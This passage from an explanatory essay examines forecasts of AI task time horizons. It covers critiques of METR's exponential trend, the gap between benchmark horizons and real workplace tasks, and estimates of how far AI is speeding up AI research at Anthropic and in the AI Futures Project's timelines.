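Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model, in which an AI's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its ability to reason step by step, each following its own S-curve. Basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The model nearly matches METR's trend until July 2026, when the model's forecast levels off. METR's November results show continued exponential growth on tasks that a program can check, which is evidence against the plateau, though only a few months have passed. Ge and colleagues present their models as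 alternatives to consider and accept that another breakthrough could sustain growth, much as a new technology can extend a chain of S-curves.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) accept the exponential trend but question what an increase in the horizon means. They used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

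This affects the horizons of older models most, because the best models passed through that range in 2023 and 2024. Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's, and most of the gain came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's overall ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, those estimates nearly matched METR's chart. METR's straight line may therefore describe a steady rise in ability at software tasks more accurately than task length.

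Forecasts depend more on how difficulty changes with task length above 30 hours, which nobody has measured. If difficulty levels off there, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, the time horizon could go from 16 hours to 167 with little improvement in AI. If difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon could stall while AI keeps improving at the same pace. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the pattern of the existing ones.

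Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, but one more point on a benchmark, or one more doubling of a horizon, may not always be the same amount of extra capability. Benchmarks can show that one AI is better than another but not how much better. Lewis points out that for an ability such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally would matter far more than any later improvement in the success rate.

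If Lewis is right, the chart can't show that capability itself grows exponentially. A forecaster can still predict when an AI will complete a 167-hour task, because the prediction is about hours, which are equal units. But the prediction loses some of its support. Engineers can explain why a transistor's area, which has a physical meaning, shrinks by a similar percentage each generation. There is no comparable explanation for why the logarithm of human working time should rise in a straight line.

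### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has complete instructions and a program that can mark the answer. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who knows the project would often need less time. It found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. When METR first published the trend in March 2025, AI agents couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

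AI also does worse when the work requires judgement. In one of METR's new tasks, AI models designed evaluations of other AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks bear on whether AI can automate AI research, because a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running before anyone can check the results. Newsroom America notes that developers have more trouble applying reinforcement learning to such decisions, since success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

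OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well their AI systems handle their own staff's real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with the horizons that forecasters derive from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best AI available on 1 September 2026, the derived horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes.

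A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 18 months at 3.6 months each, and a factor of 133 is seven doublings, which take 25 months. So if horizons for real work grow as fast as benchmark horizons, they reach any given length about a year and a half to two years later. Naam argues that the delay is getting longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Those four months are little more than one doubling time, so the data are much weaker evidence about the growth rate than about the current gap.

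One of the three objections Naam records to his comparison is that the Epoch index may not be the best measure to compare with. This is fair, because the figure of 26.7 hours is extrapolated using the index, not measured by METR. But the problem remains, because even METR's direct estimate for Opus 4.6, a little over one hour, is several times the internal figures for newer AI systems.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable figures. If Anthropic is ahead, the gap between benchmarks and real work could be smaller for its models, but outsiders can't check this.

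The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an AI then has to complete 94% of the possible ones. With β at 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. If more than 20% are impossible, no 80% horizon exists. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of a 33-fold gap, but a constant share of them would not make the internal horizon grow more slowly.

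AI also sometimes does better than its horizon suggests. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a large game to a new programming language. The results were imperfect, but each project would have taken a person weeks or months. All these projects had very clear specifications, and a programmer could test each part as it was finished. A single horizon doesn't distinguish long tasks from tasks that are hard to specify.

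### AI that speeds up AI research

All the dates so far assume a constant doubling time. AI could shorten it by doing some of the research that produces better AI. Suppose the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r less time than the one before. Then n doublings take

T · (1 − (1 − r)^n) / r

months. Over a few doublings the difference is small. With T at 3.6 months and r at 10%, the 3.4 doublings to a month-long task take 11 months instead of 12.

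Over many doublings, it makes a large difference whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that an automated coder, the milestone in the group's forecasts, needs an 80% horizon of one working year. According to the AI Futures Project, he had previously estimated three years, and he assumed a current doubling time of four months. A working year of 2,000 hours is about 10.8 doublings from the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches a working year after 43 months, in September 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it does so after 27 months, in about May 2028, close to Kokotajlo's published median of mid-2028. With doubling times that shrink at this rate, the formula gives an infinite horizon after 40 months.

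In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project say that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

One of several estimates of that speed-up comes from a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). People had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment used one task with an easily measured result, and it compared two AI models rather than working with and without AI.

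Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers get more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, the pace of AI progress may not have doubled, because it also depends on computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase just because researchers work faster.

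METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated overall progress directly. METR concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Anthropic had given METR access to its staff and to internal data on training and computing power.

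Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw everything were uncertain. The remaining public evidence is mostly AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

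Lewis's objection applies strongly to the AECI figure. Progress is 1.9 times as fast only if a point on the index represents the same improvement in 2026 as in 2024. The choice of models matters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) The case for a lasting acceleration is stronger when the index includes models that Anthropic has not released.

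The assessment changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is an AI that a company would dismiss all its human researchers to keep. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

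They checked the new date in several ways. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already does gives late 2027, and extrapolating what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to scenarios with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, gives February 2027. Most of these methods rely on information from one company, so they are less independent than they appear. People also tend to misjudge their own productivity, which makes the mid-2028 estimate less reliable.

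The forecast also depends on where in METR's range the true value lies. If Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of only 1.3 and AI accounts for 80% of that, the AI-driven speed-up is 1.23. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026, so this result would be in line with his expectations and give little reason to bring the dates forward.

Other evidence from the same group points to slower progress. In 2025, its members published *AI 2027*, a scenario that predicted month by month how AI would develop. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A speed-up of 1.7 would be five months ahead of the scenario. Both figures could be right if research inside Anthropic has sped up but the effect has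 not yet reached released products.

In that case it should soon appear in METR's measurements of public models. If AI doubled the present pace, the doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 1.8, and horizons would grow about 100-fold a year instead of tenfold. METR could detect a change of that size within months, provided its tasks are long enough.
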